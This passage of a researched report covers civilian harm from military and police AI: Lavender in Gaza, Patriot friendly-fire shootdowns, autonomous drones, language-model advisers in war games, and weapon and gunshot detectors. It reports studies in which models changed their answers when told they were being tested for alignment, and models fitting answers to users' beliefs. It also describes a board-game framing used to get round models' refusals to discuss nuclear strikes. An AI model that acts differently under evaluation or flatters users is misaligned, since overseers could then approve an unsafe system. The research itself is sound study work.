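The same extract describes officers spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male. This check could remove women marked by mistake but not men, so it would have left most errors in place. At that rate, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about five working weeks.

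The officers also said that the army allowed strikes on a low-ranking member of Hamas that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. The limit could reach 100 for a commander, according to Nordot. Fortune (2024) reports that the army often bombed men at home, using other automated systems to tell when they had arrived, and that some systems often misjudged how many other people were there.

The IDF disputes this account. Its spokespeople told the Guardian that it attacks only military targets and follows the rule of proportionality. The IDF also denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. An IDF spokesman quoted by Space War said that analysts must examine each case independently, and an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve each target.

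These accounts conflict mainly over how people used Lavender. An order may require independent analysis even if officers under pressure spend only 20 seconds on it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that nobody can fully verify them without access to the IDF's systems. RUSI nevertheless judges that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

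### Harm from errors and harm from policy

Most of the civilian deaths in such a campaign could result from the number of bystander deaths the army permits per strike rather than from the software's mistakes. Suppose an army bombs 100 men whom software has marked as fighters, ten of whom are civilians. Each strike also kills 15 bystanders, the lower of the limits reported for strikes on junior Hamas members. The strikes kill 1,510 civilians, of whom 1,500 are bystanders and ten are men marked by mistake.

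| | Strikes | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of men wrongly marked, 15 bystanders per strike | 100 | 1,510 |
| Nobody wrongly marked, 15 bystanders per strike | 90 | 1,350 |
| 10% of men wrongly marked, 1 bystander per strike | 100 | 110 |

Perfect software would prevent 11% of these deaths, while a limit of one bystander would prevent 93%. This shows why the civilian share of deaths can't measure Lavender's accuracy, since 94% of the dead in the first row are civilians even though the software is right 90% of the time. These figures aren't estimates for Gaza, because real strikes don't all reach the limit. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* reports that, according to Israeli military data, 83% of the Palestinians Israeli forces had killed in Gaza by May 2025 were civilians. That figure combines the effects of wrong names, bad estimates, choice of weapons and permitted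 deaths.

An assessment limited to unintended harm would miss most of the deaths in the first row, because the commander expected the bystanders to die and accepted it. Only the ten wrongly marked men and the people killed because of those mistakes would clearly count against the software. Any bystanders the software had failed to count would also be unintended deaths. The system might pass its safety assessment while the campaign killed far more civilians than fighters.

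Georgia Tech (2026) argues that whether decision support systems succeed or fail in war depends more on organisations than on technology. This is persuasive about Gaza, since people set the limits on civilian deaths and decided how long to spend on each name. But the software also affects which policies are practical. An army can't bomb thousands of low-ranking fighters at home unless it has their names and knows when they are there. The reported limits on civilian deaths, which Fortune described as unprecedented, would have mattered much less if the list had contained only 50 senior commanders.

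Countries can also use similar software under different limits. According to GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026), Manson heard from US officials who had examined the IDF's methods that they saw no violation of the law of war, though they thought Israel was relying more heavily on automation. Critics dispute the officials' legal view because they regard the reported limits as disproportionate.

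### Which data would settle the dispute?

Measuring whether AI-assisted targeting raises or lowers harm to civilians would require records of every strike, including those that harmed no civilians. *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas* (Morais Figueiredo and Lewis, 2025) recommends recording the weapon, the type of target, the circumstances of the attack, the location and the civilian harm expected beforehand. An armed force could also record which AI outputs its staff used, what the screen showed and how long the review lasted. After the strike, investigators would record the number of civilians killed and injured, using reports from residents and outside organisations as well as the military's own video.

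Militaries can keep such records. The international force in Afghanistan tracked civilian harm in a spreadsheet, and CNA compared the figures every month. In January 2011, CNA noticed that several types of operation were becoming more dangerous to civilians, and commanders changed them. The Pentagon still reports some civilian casualties to Congress. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), the Pentagon accepted in its latest report that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians.

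Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes that Congress make the Pentagon disclose which algorithms contributed to any incident of civilian harm. This would have helped al-Rawi's family, but it couldn't show whether AI makes strikes safer, because it would cover only the strikes that harmed civilians. If AI contributed to 80 of 100 harmful strikes but to 95% of all strikes, the strikes without it were more likely to harm civilians.

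Researchers would also need to compare similar strikes. If AI nominates warehouses while people choose moving vehicles, a difference in civilian deaths could come from the type of target. Researchers would also have to count deaths across the whole campaign, because an average per strike would not reflect an increase in the number of strikes.

If 14% of strikes without AI harmed civilians, comparing about 300 strikes with AI and 300 without would probably be enough to detect a fall to 7%. In the Iran campaign, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes, according to Foreign Policy in Focus, which leaves very few strikes without AI for comparison.

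The Pentagon could still test individual features. It could give half of its planning teams, chosen at random, Palantir's new check for outdated intelligence a few months before the rest. If those teams rejected more bad targets and their strikes killed fewer civilians, that would be good evidence that the check works. The Pentagon would also need to record whether the teams used the time they saved to examine each target more closely or to add more targets to the list.

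## What goes wrong when the machine itself takes the action?

As far as anyone has shown, a person approved each of the strikes described so far, even if the review took only seconds. An autonomous weapon system that mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle attacks it without anyone approving the strike.

The weapon can also repeat the mistake before anyone notices. A crew that destroys a tractor may see the wreck and look harder at the next one, but the software applies the same test again and probably gets the same result. Every other weapon running that version applies the same test too, so ten of them might all misidentify tractors, which is unlikely to happen with ten separate crews.

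The best-documented accidents come from air defence, where missiles can arrive too fast for people to handle each one. These accidents happened long before today's AI.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In 2003 its software classified objects by rules that engineers had written, not by patterns learned from data. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

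Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more traffic and objects are easier to confuse, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles.

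In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The battery's crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

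The British inquiry, summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes. Engineers had based the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many types in use worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so its crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them.

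The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. US Central Command blamed the IFF failure and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The IFF failure explains why the Tornado did not identify itself, but the software classified it as a missile because the classification criteria were broad.

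After this accident, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody could check again before firing. On 2 April, near Karbala in Iraq, interference produced a false ballistic missile track. Hawley writes that the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare to fire. But a battery in automatic mode with a target on its screen fires as soon as a launcher is ready. The interceptor flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, and its seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

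In Central Command's different account, summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch. The two accounts may describe the same order, since Hawley calls the instruction to make the launchers ready "tantamount to an order to engage." If Hawley is right about what the officer meant, the standby rule failed because the person lifting it did not know, or forgot, what would happen next. The second battery's report was also weaker confirmation than it seemed, because both batteries' reports came from the same type of system.

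An operator could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so, but Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thinks the board judged with hindsight, because the crew probably never knew they were shooting at an aircraft.

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion, and two were friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives this as an error rate of 18%. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same period, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, so Patriot shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000. Friendly aircraft still made up nearly a fifth of the targets Patriot fired on, because there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

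The other nine shots were at Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which caused any damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Board called this a substantial success, but recommended giving operators more control. That can also make the defence too slow. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask. Luckily, no more missiles came after this order, which Hawley says in effect took Patriot out of the war.

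### Which lessons apply to software that learns?

Learned software is harder to repair than Patriot was, because engineers could read Patriot's faulty rule and narrow it. An image model that has learned to recognise trucks from thousands of pictures contains no such rule, so its developers have to retrain it. Because retraining may change its answers on other objects, they then need to test it again from the start.

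A learned model's failures are also harder to foresee than Patriot's, because the model can fail wherever conditions differ from its training. Patriot's criteria at least showed in advance which flight paths would count as a missile. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with learned models in civilian robots.

The lessons about crews apply to both kinds of software. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot misclassified some objects, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews about it. An army could easily make the same mistake with an image model. Hawley argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever mode it is in. Hawley adds that similar errors still occurred in tests of later Patriot software when events did not go as expected.

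Patriot also treated the lack of a transponder reply as a sign of an enemy. That works only if friendly transponders work, and the Board found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Civilians on the ground are worse off than the Tornado crew because a farmer's truck has no transponder. A ground weapon has to classify the truck by its shape, heat or movement, and any of these may resemble a military vehicle's.

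### Drones that finish an attack alone

Drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts their radio link are now common in Ukraine. Trench Art reports that Ukrainian forces began using AI on a large scale to steer short-range explosive drones in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Typically, the operator watches the drone's video and marks a target. The software looks for the same object in each new frame and steers towards it. The Ukrainian defence ministry also describes software that recognises military equipment and marks it automatically (Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026)).

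A study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, found that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%, as Breaking Defense (2025) reports. Fewer misses may protect people nearby, because a drone that loses its link has to come down somewhere. But the success rate measures whether drones reach their targets, so a drone that flies accurately into the wrong truck could count as a success.

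Once the link is cut, the operator can no longer correct a mistake in the last seconds. If a bus passes in front of the marked truck, the tracker may switch to the bus. The ministry says its software reduces misidentification by comparing shape, surface texture and heat, but this is a government's claim about its own weapon. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that the models need constant new battlefield data to stay accurate as the enemy adapts.

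AI-guided drones are now numerous enough for rare errors to matter. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. The true error rate is not public, but if 6,000 of the drones used AI and one in 1,000 of those locked on to the wrong object, that would be six wrong attacks.

Weapons that choose their own targets are rarer, and reports of their use are harder to confirm. A UN report in 2021 suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link, but the manufacturer disputes that they were autonomous. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) recounts a stronger case, which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed to New Scientist. In a one-off test near Bakhmut in 2024, ten drones flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything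 they found, and two Russian soldiers died. The drones were meant to kill soldiers, but under the same instructions they would presumably have attacked a civilian too.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, says experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

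The evidence that the drone was autonomous is fairly good. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New York Times, which relied on Ukrainian officials and experts who had examined the wreckage. The drone was one of about six that flew together without sending radio signals. They had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. One computer's unencrypted memory held images of the terrain and code showing which objects the software could recognise. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, though the article does not show the one that killed the three civilians.

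An operator had still chosen the petrol station as the target, and the software was meant to pick the exact point of impact, reportedly a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby before the software could do this. Nobody has established whether the software, the airframe or the planned route was at fault. Anyone who sends a bomb to a city petrol station can expect to kill civilians, so the deaths may not have been unintended.

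The San Juan Daily Star reports that opponents of self-targeting drones warn that the drones may fail to tell civilians from combatants. That fear is reasonable, but no published finding about Zaporizhzhia shows that the software mistook a person or a building for something else.

### Accidents in trials

A 2012 Pentagon directive, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists human error, malfunctions, coding errors, jamming and decoys among the causes of unintended engagements. In August 2025 Reuters reported on a US Navy trial off California in which one drone boat stalled and another ran into it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters' source blamed both accidents on a mixture of software failures and human error.

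Neither boat is known to have misidentified anything. The captain's accident also shows that a drone boat can be dangerous without a weapon, since a heavy hull that moves unexpectedly can kill people working beside it.

### When automated systems react to each other

Two systems can each follow sensible rules and still start a fight that nobody ordered. Suppose one navy programs its patrol boats to switch on their targeting radar, as a warning, when a foreign boat comes within five kilometres. The other navy programs its boats to treat targeting radar as the start of an attack and to fire first. If a current carries two of their boats within five kilometres of each other, the first boat switches on its radar and the second launches missiles seconds later. Each navy may have tested its own boats thoroughly, but they could not have tested them together, because neither would show its rules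 to an enemy. Human captains might have made the same mistake, but they could also have radioed each other to clarify their intentions.

Something similar happened in 2003 between two systems on the same side. A Patriot radar wrongly tracked a US fighter, and the aircraft bombed the radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Defense Science Board adds that the Americans in the aircraft believed the battery was an enemy missile system. A person decided to fire, but had to base that decision on what another system's radar was doing.

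### Limits on what the weapon can do

Engineers can restrict where and for how long a weapon searches. A shorter search, like a shorter target list, leaves fewer chances for a mistake. Suppose 60 civilian vehicles an hour use a road, and the software has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of mistaking each for a military truck. A drone that searches for half an hour has about a 3% chance of making a mistake. Over 24 hours, the chance rises to about 76%. A time limit therefore greatly reduces the risk, but it doesn't protect the vehicles that pass in the first half hour, and 100 drones with the same limit would still make about three mistakes in total.

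A limit on the search area works only if the drone can determine its position. Because jamming disrupts satellite navigation, Ukrainian drones compare camera images with stored images of the ground. If snow or shelling has changed the ground, a drone might cross the boundary without detecting it. A boundary also can't stop civilians from entering the area after launch.

Restricting a weapon to certain types of target works best when few civilian objects resemble those targets. Israel's Harpy drone, in use since the early 1990s, attacks radar transmitters, and a family car is much harder to confuse with a radar transmitter than with a truck. But the restriction does not protect a technician or a passer-by standing next to the radar.

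Permission to attack can also cover only one particular group of targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The drones could search the area for single tanks, but nobody has checked whether those tanks belong to the original formation or what is now beside them.

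Self-deactivation makes a weapon harmless after a set time or a failed attack, so that it doesn't kill someone who finds it later. Self-deactivation doesn't protect anyone during the attack, and it can fail. If it failed in 1% of 10,000 drones that hadn't exploded, 100 would still be live. Some of the Russian AI drones sent to Zaporizhzhia didn't explode and stayed largely intact, though it is not known whether they had a self-deactivation mechanism.

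An abort command lets an operator call off an attack after launch, for instance when a child walks into view. It requires a working link, enough time and somebody who recognises the mistake. The Patriot operators who shot down the F/A-18 could have aborted the missile but saw no reason to. The drones over Zaporizhzhia had no antenna to receive a command. Designers could make a drone break off whenever it loses its link, but the enemy could then stop it by jamming the link, which is the problem onboard targeting is meant to solve.

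## What happens when language models advise analysts and commanders?

Most of the software described so far marks objects, scores people or steers weapons, but language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, produce text. Analysts and planners now use them to summarise reports, answer questions about classified files and draft plans. A false sentence looks just like a true one, so these models' mistakes are harder to spot than a box wrongly drawn round a rock, which an analyst can easily recognise by zooming in.

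### What staff use them for

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to run AI from seven companies on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. It added Oracle later that day, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists the aims as faster "data synthesis", better understanding of the situation and help with decisions in complex operations, but mentions no standard of accuracy. In a June memorandum, Trump told agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors quickly, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

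The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, had 1.3 million users in its first five months. On 31 August, ChatGPT joined the tools approved for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). About 3 million military and civilian staff are getting access to ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT*).

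In April Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026)). He expects all the agency's analytic platforms to have AI "co-workers" within two years (Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026)). He said they would help analysts with basic tasks but not do their thinking for them.

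In planning, the main product is a course of action, one of several possible plans that staff put before a commander. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes two US projects that generate such plans. Defense Llama, from November 2024, is a version of Meta's Llama 3 that the company Scale AI adapted for military use. Thunderforge, which began in March 2025, is meant to draft plans and orders for US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, and to play out the alternatives in automated war games.

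The models behind these tools can change quickly. Maven had finished switching away from Claude months before September 2026, after a contract dispute with Anthropic, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT and found Grok much faster, but neither remark is evidence that the models are accurate. Another official told Vincent that staff must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Under a rule like that, a model's error can get into a document that a person wrote.

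### How an error travels

The invented case below follows one report from an informant to a commander.

| Stage | Wording | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Informant's report | "A trader heard that fighters hid rockets under the bakery last spring. He has not been inside." | Nothing yet |
| Model's summary | "Fighters hide rockets under the bakery." | The rumour has become a fact, and the date has gone |
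| Model's answer to "What shows that the bakery is an arms store?" | "Three reports confirm it." | All three repeat the trader, and the answer omits a patrol that found only flour |
| Analyst's assessment | "The bakery is very likely an arms store." | The analyst has counted one rumour three times |
| Model's draft plan | "Bomb it tonight, bomb it at dawn, or seize it." | No option to look again |

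The commander compared three plans, but all of them depend on the same rumour. If the commander chooses the first, the bomb may kill people working the night shift. Automation bias makes it less likely that anyone will go back to the informant's report.

The analyst's question made things worse because it assumed the answer. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites earlier research in which models adjusted their answers to the user's beliefs. Other research it cites found that a model's explanation can omit what affected its answer, so asking for an explanation is not a dependable check. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that the models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. The article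 does not measure how often these problems occur.

A model can also invent a fact or attach a real one to the wrong person. References help only if somebody opens them, because a cited report may be real and still not support the claim. An official told Vincent that Claude, on a home computer, did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Checking every claim would take up some of the time saved, so a busy analyst has a reason to skip the checks.

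The same tools could catch some of these errors. An analyst who asked for evidence that there was no arms store might get the patrol's report in seconds, whereas a person searching hundreds of files by hand could easily miss it.

### Different answers to the same question

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models contradict themselves. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about crises in which a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. In the crisis scenarios, the model chose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

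Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models ran at a setting that allows some randomness. A stricter setting would make the answers more repeatable but not better founded.

Variation in a model's answers matters when people ask the same question more than once. Suppose a model recommends a strike in 20% of runs. An officer who asks it five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one such recommendation (1 − 0.8⁵). If the officer forwards only that answer, the commander can't tell that the model usually doesn't recommend a strike.

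Jensen and colleagues recommend running each question several times and reporting how far the answers agree. Staff could do this easily, and any disagreement would at least show them that the advice was weak. Agreement is less informative, since Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

### What targets do models choose?

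Drinkall tested three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, in a simulated air war. In each run, the same model played all six invented countries for 14 turns. On every turn, each country could take three actions from a menu of 30, which included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian ones such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" objects that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as bridges and power stations. Each model played 30 runs, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

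| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Strikes on civilian targets are unlawful, but strikes on dual-use targets may be lawful. Drinkall also used past attacks to estimate the civilian casualties from each of these strikes, ranging from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average for the models' strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of the war to 27.7 in the last five.

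A run allowed up to 252 actions (6 × 14 × 3). Random choices would have produced about 42 civilian strikes, so even Llama clearly tended to avoid civilian targets. But a targeting adviser that occasionally proposes bombing a hospital is still dangerous, particularly if the proposal uses a neutral label such as "site 14" and nobody checks what the site is.

Drinkall acknowledges that half the available options were strikes, which may have encouraged attacks. The study did not compare the models with human officers, and the models are now old. The differences between the models probably matter more than the totals. Llama struck civilian targets significantly more often than Gemini in identical situations, although 30 runs were too few to tell whether GPT-4o's rate differed from either. Replacing the model inside a planning tool could therefore change the advice even if the interface looked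 the same to the user.

### Simulated nuclear crises

This research follows the pattern of a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which language models ran eight invented countries. According to Jensen and colleagues, most of those models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Another early study used a war game between the US and China and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

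*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and random accidents sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one.

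| Furthest point reached, share of games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| At least a threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 sides, counting both sides when it played itself, so 7% is a single case. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a large nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini's one all-out war was deliberate.

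Deadlines seem to have made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17% of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a test without time pressure could make a model look much more cautious than it would be in a fast-moving crisis.

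Even when losing, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position. After a nuclear threat or other nuclear move, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

### Does a game predict real advice?

GPT-5.2's results are a good reason for doubt because they depend so heavily on the test. The model used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games, but Jensen and colleagues found that every model, including GPT-5.2, chose nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers. In a third study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike every time it was tested in English. The results differ partly because Payne counts a game if the model used nuclear weapons on any turn, and partly because the tests set different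 tasks.

Touchent's test is the most artificial. The model advises a country whose opponent has no nuclear weapons and can't retaliate. Touchent tells the model that the leaders expect to win and that a launch wins immediately, and never mentions civilians. Touchent presented the scenario as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model that launches in this game is following the rules it was given, so its choice reveals little about what it would tell a general.

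*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared models with human participants in geopolitical simulations and found that both tended to choose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. A high escalation rate in a study without human participants may therefore reflect the scenario more than the model.

The researchers reply, persuasively, that real users also phrase their questions in different ways, so an answer that depends on phrasing is itself a hazard. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason about the same English question in Japanese instead of English, its launch rate fell from 93% to 37%. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more after a prompt that primed them for coercion, and much less after one that stressed norms. An officer who describes a planning task as an exercise to be won could make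 a model escalate more without meaning to.

Some findings are also more consistent across models than the raw rates. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested four models that chose war at very different rates. Having several rival powers in the game increased the rate for all four, by 5 to 30 percentage points. Games may therefore be useful for finding the conditions that make a model more aggressive, even if they can't predict how often it will give aggressive advice.

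Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Chupilkin asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, and varied the chance of success, public support and three kinds of negative consequence. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell. The chance of success had the greatest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the greatest effect on 12 when it was added. An agency may therefore approve a model that behaves differently at work if its safety test is recognisable as a test.

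None of these experiments took place in a military setting. They used commercial models without classified files, military instructions or trained staff to question the answers, and adding any of these could make the advice better or worse. Jensen and colleagues call for independent tests of each system in the form its users will have.

The experiments also concentrate on the advice a commander is most likely to question. A recommendation to use nuclear weapons would alarm almost anyone, but nobody is likely to notice when a summary omits the words "a trader heard", which mark a claim as hearsay. An agency could measure how often this happens by testing its own tool on several hundred old reports whose doubts and gaps it has already listed, then counting how many of those doubts and gaps the summaries leave out.

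## How do AI errors in policing lead to injury or death?

An AI error in police work can hurt someone in two ways. A false alarm can send armed officers to a person who poses no threat, and a missed danger can leave a victim without protection. Police usually discover a false alarm soon after they arrive, but may not learn of a missed danger until someone has died.

### Cameras that look for guns

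After the armed stop at Kenwood High School, Maryland's inspector general for education examined how Omnilert's camera software performed across Baltimore County. According to Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. Of the alerts that still reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both percentages held throughout, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects reached the schools, and fewer than four required a call to the police.

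The students conclude in their lawsuit that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. This overstates the share, because some alerts showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. The figures also don't include the number of real guns the software missed.

The lawsuit also alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. The county's record suggests that such a score is poorly calibrated, unless very few alerts score that high. The inspector general found that the bag of Doritos alone did not set off the alert. The Banner reports that the software reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, which was near his hip and holding something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. A student holding a phone could fit the same description.

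Other detectors also raise false alarms and miss weapons. The Policing Project's *Understanding AI Risk* describes a school system that gave 250 false alarms for every verified hit, a precision of about 0.4%, and still missed a student's hunting knife that someone later used in a stabbing. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector*, Hempfield Area High School was helping to train a different kind of detector but switched it off because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. Carder (2026) reports in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* that one district's system identified six real firearms. That is a real benefit, but the system's error rate can't be calculated without the number of false alerts and missed guns.

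### Gunshot detection

ShotSpotter, a widely used gunshot detector, uses microphones placed around a neighbourhood. When several of them pick up a bang, software estimates where it came from by comparing the time and angle at which the sound reached each one. A company employee then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police.

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) covers 50,176 alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. They recorded no outcome for 8,346 alerts, and leaving those out raises the share to 10.9%.

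A gunfire alert isn't necessarily false when police find no evidence of a shooting, since someone can fire into the air, pick up the casings and leave. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* goes further, arguing that the alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. That would make nearly every alert correct by definition and leave outsiders no way to check whether one was wrong.

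Newer figures separate alerts police confirmed from those they showed to be false. The New York figures come from the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. San Jose, California, tested a rival system made by Flock Safety, and Northeastern University's *The mystery of AI gunshot detection accuracy is finally unraveling* gives the results.

| | Confirmed gunfire | Confirmed false | Unclear |
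|---|---|---|---|
| New York, June 2023 | 13% | 5% | 82% |
| San Jose, first four months | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| San Jose, after recalibration in July 2023 | 81% | 7% | 12% |

New York's precision was between 13% and 95%, depending on how many of the unclear alerts were real. San Jose's was between 81% and 93% after recalibration. Recalibration may also have made the system miss more gunshots, which precision doesn't measure.

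New York's ShotSpotter contract required a score of at least 90%, calculated by dividing the number of alerts by the number of alerts plus missed shootings. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts and missed 30 shootings, for a score of 78%. Because the formula counts false alerts as successes, another 105 alerts about fireworks would have raised the score to 88%. The highest share of alerts that the New York City Comptroller found to be confirmed shootings in any sampled month was a fifth. If that share applied to the original 105 alerts, the system detected 21 of 51 shootings, or 41%.

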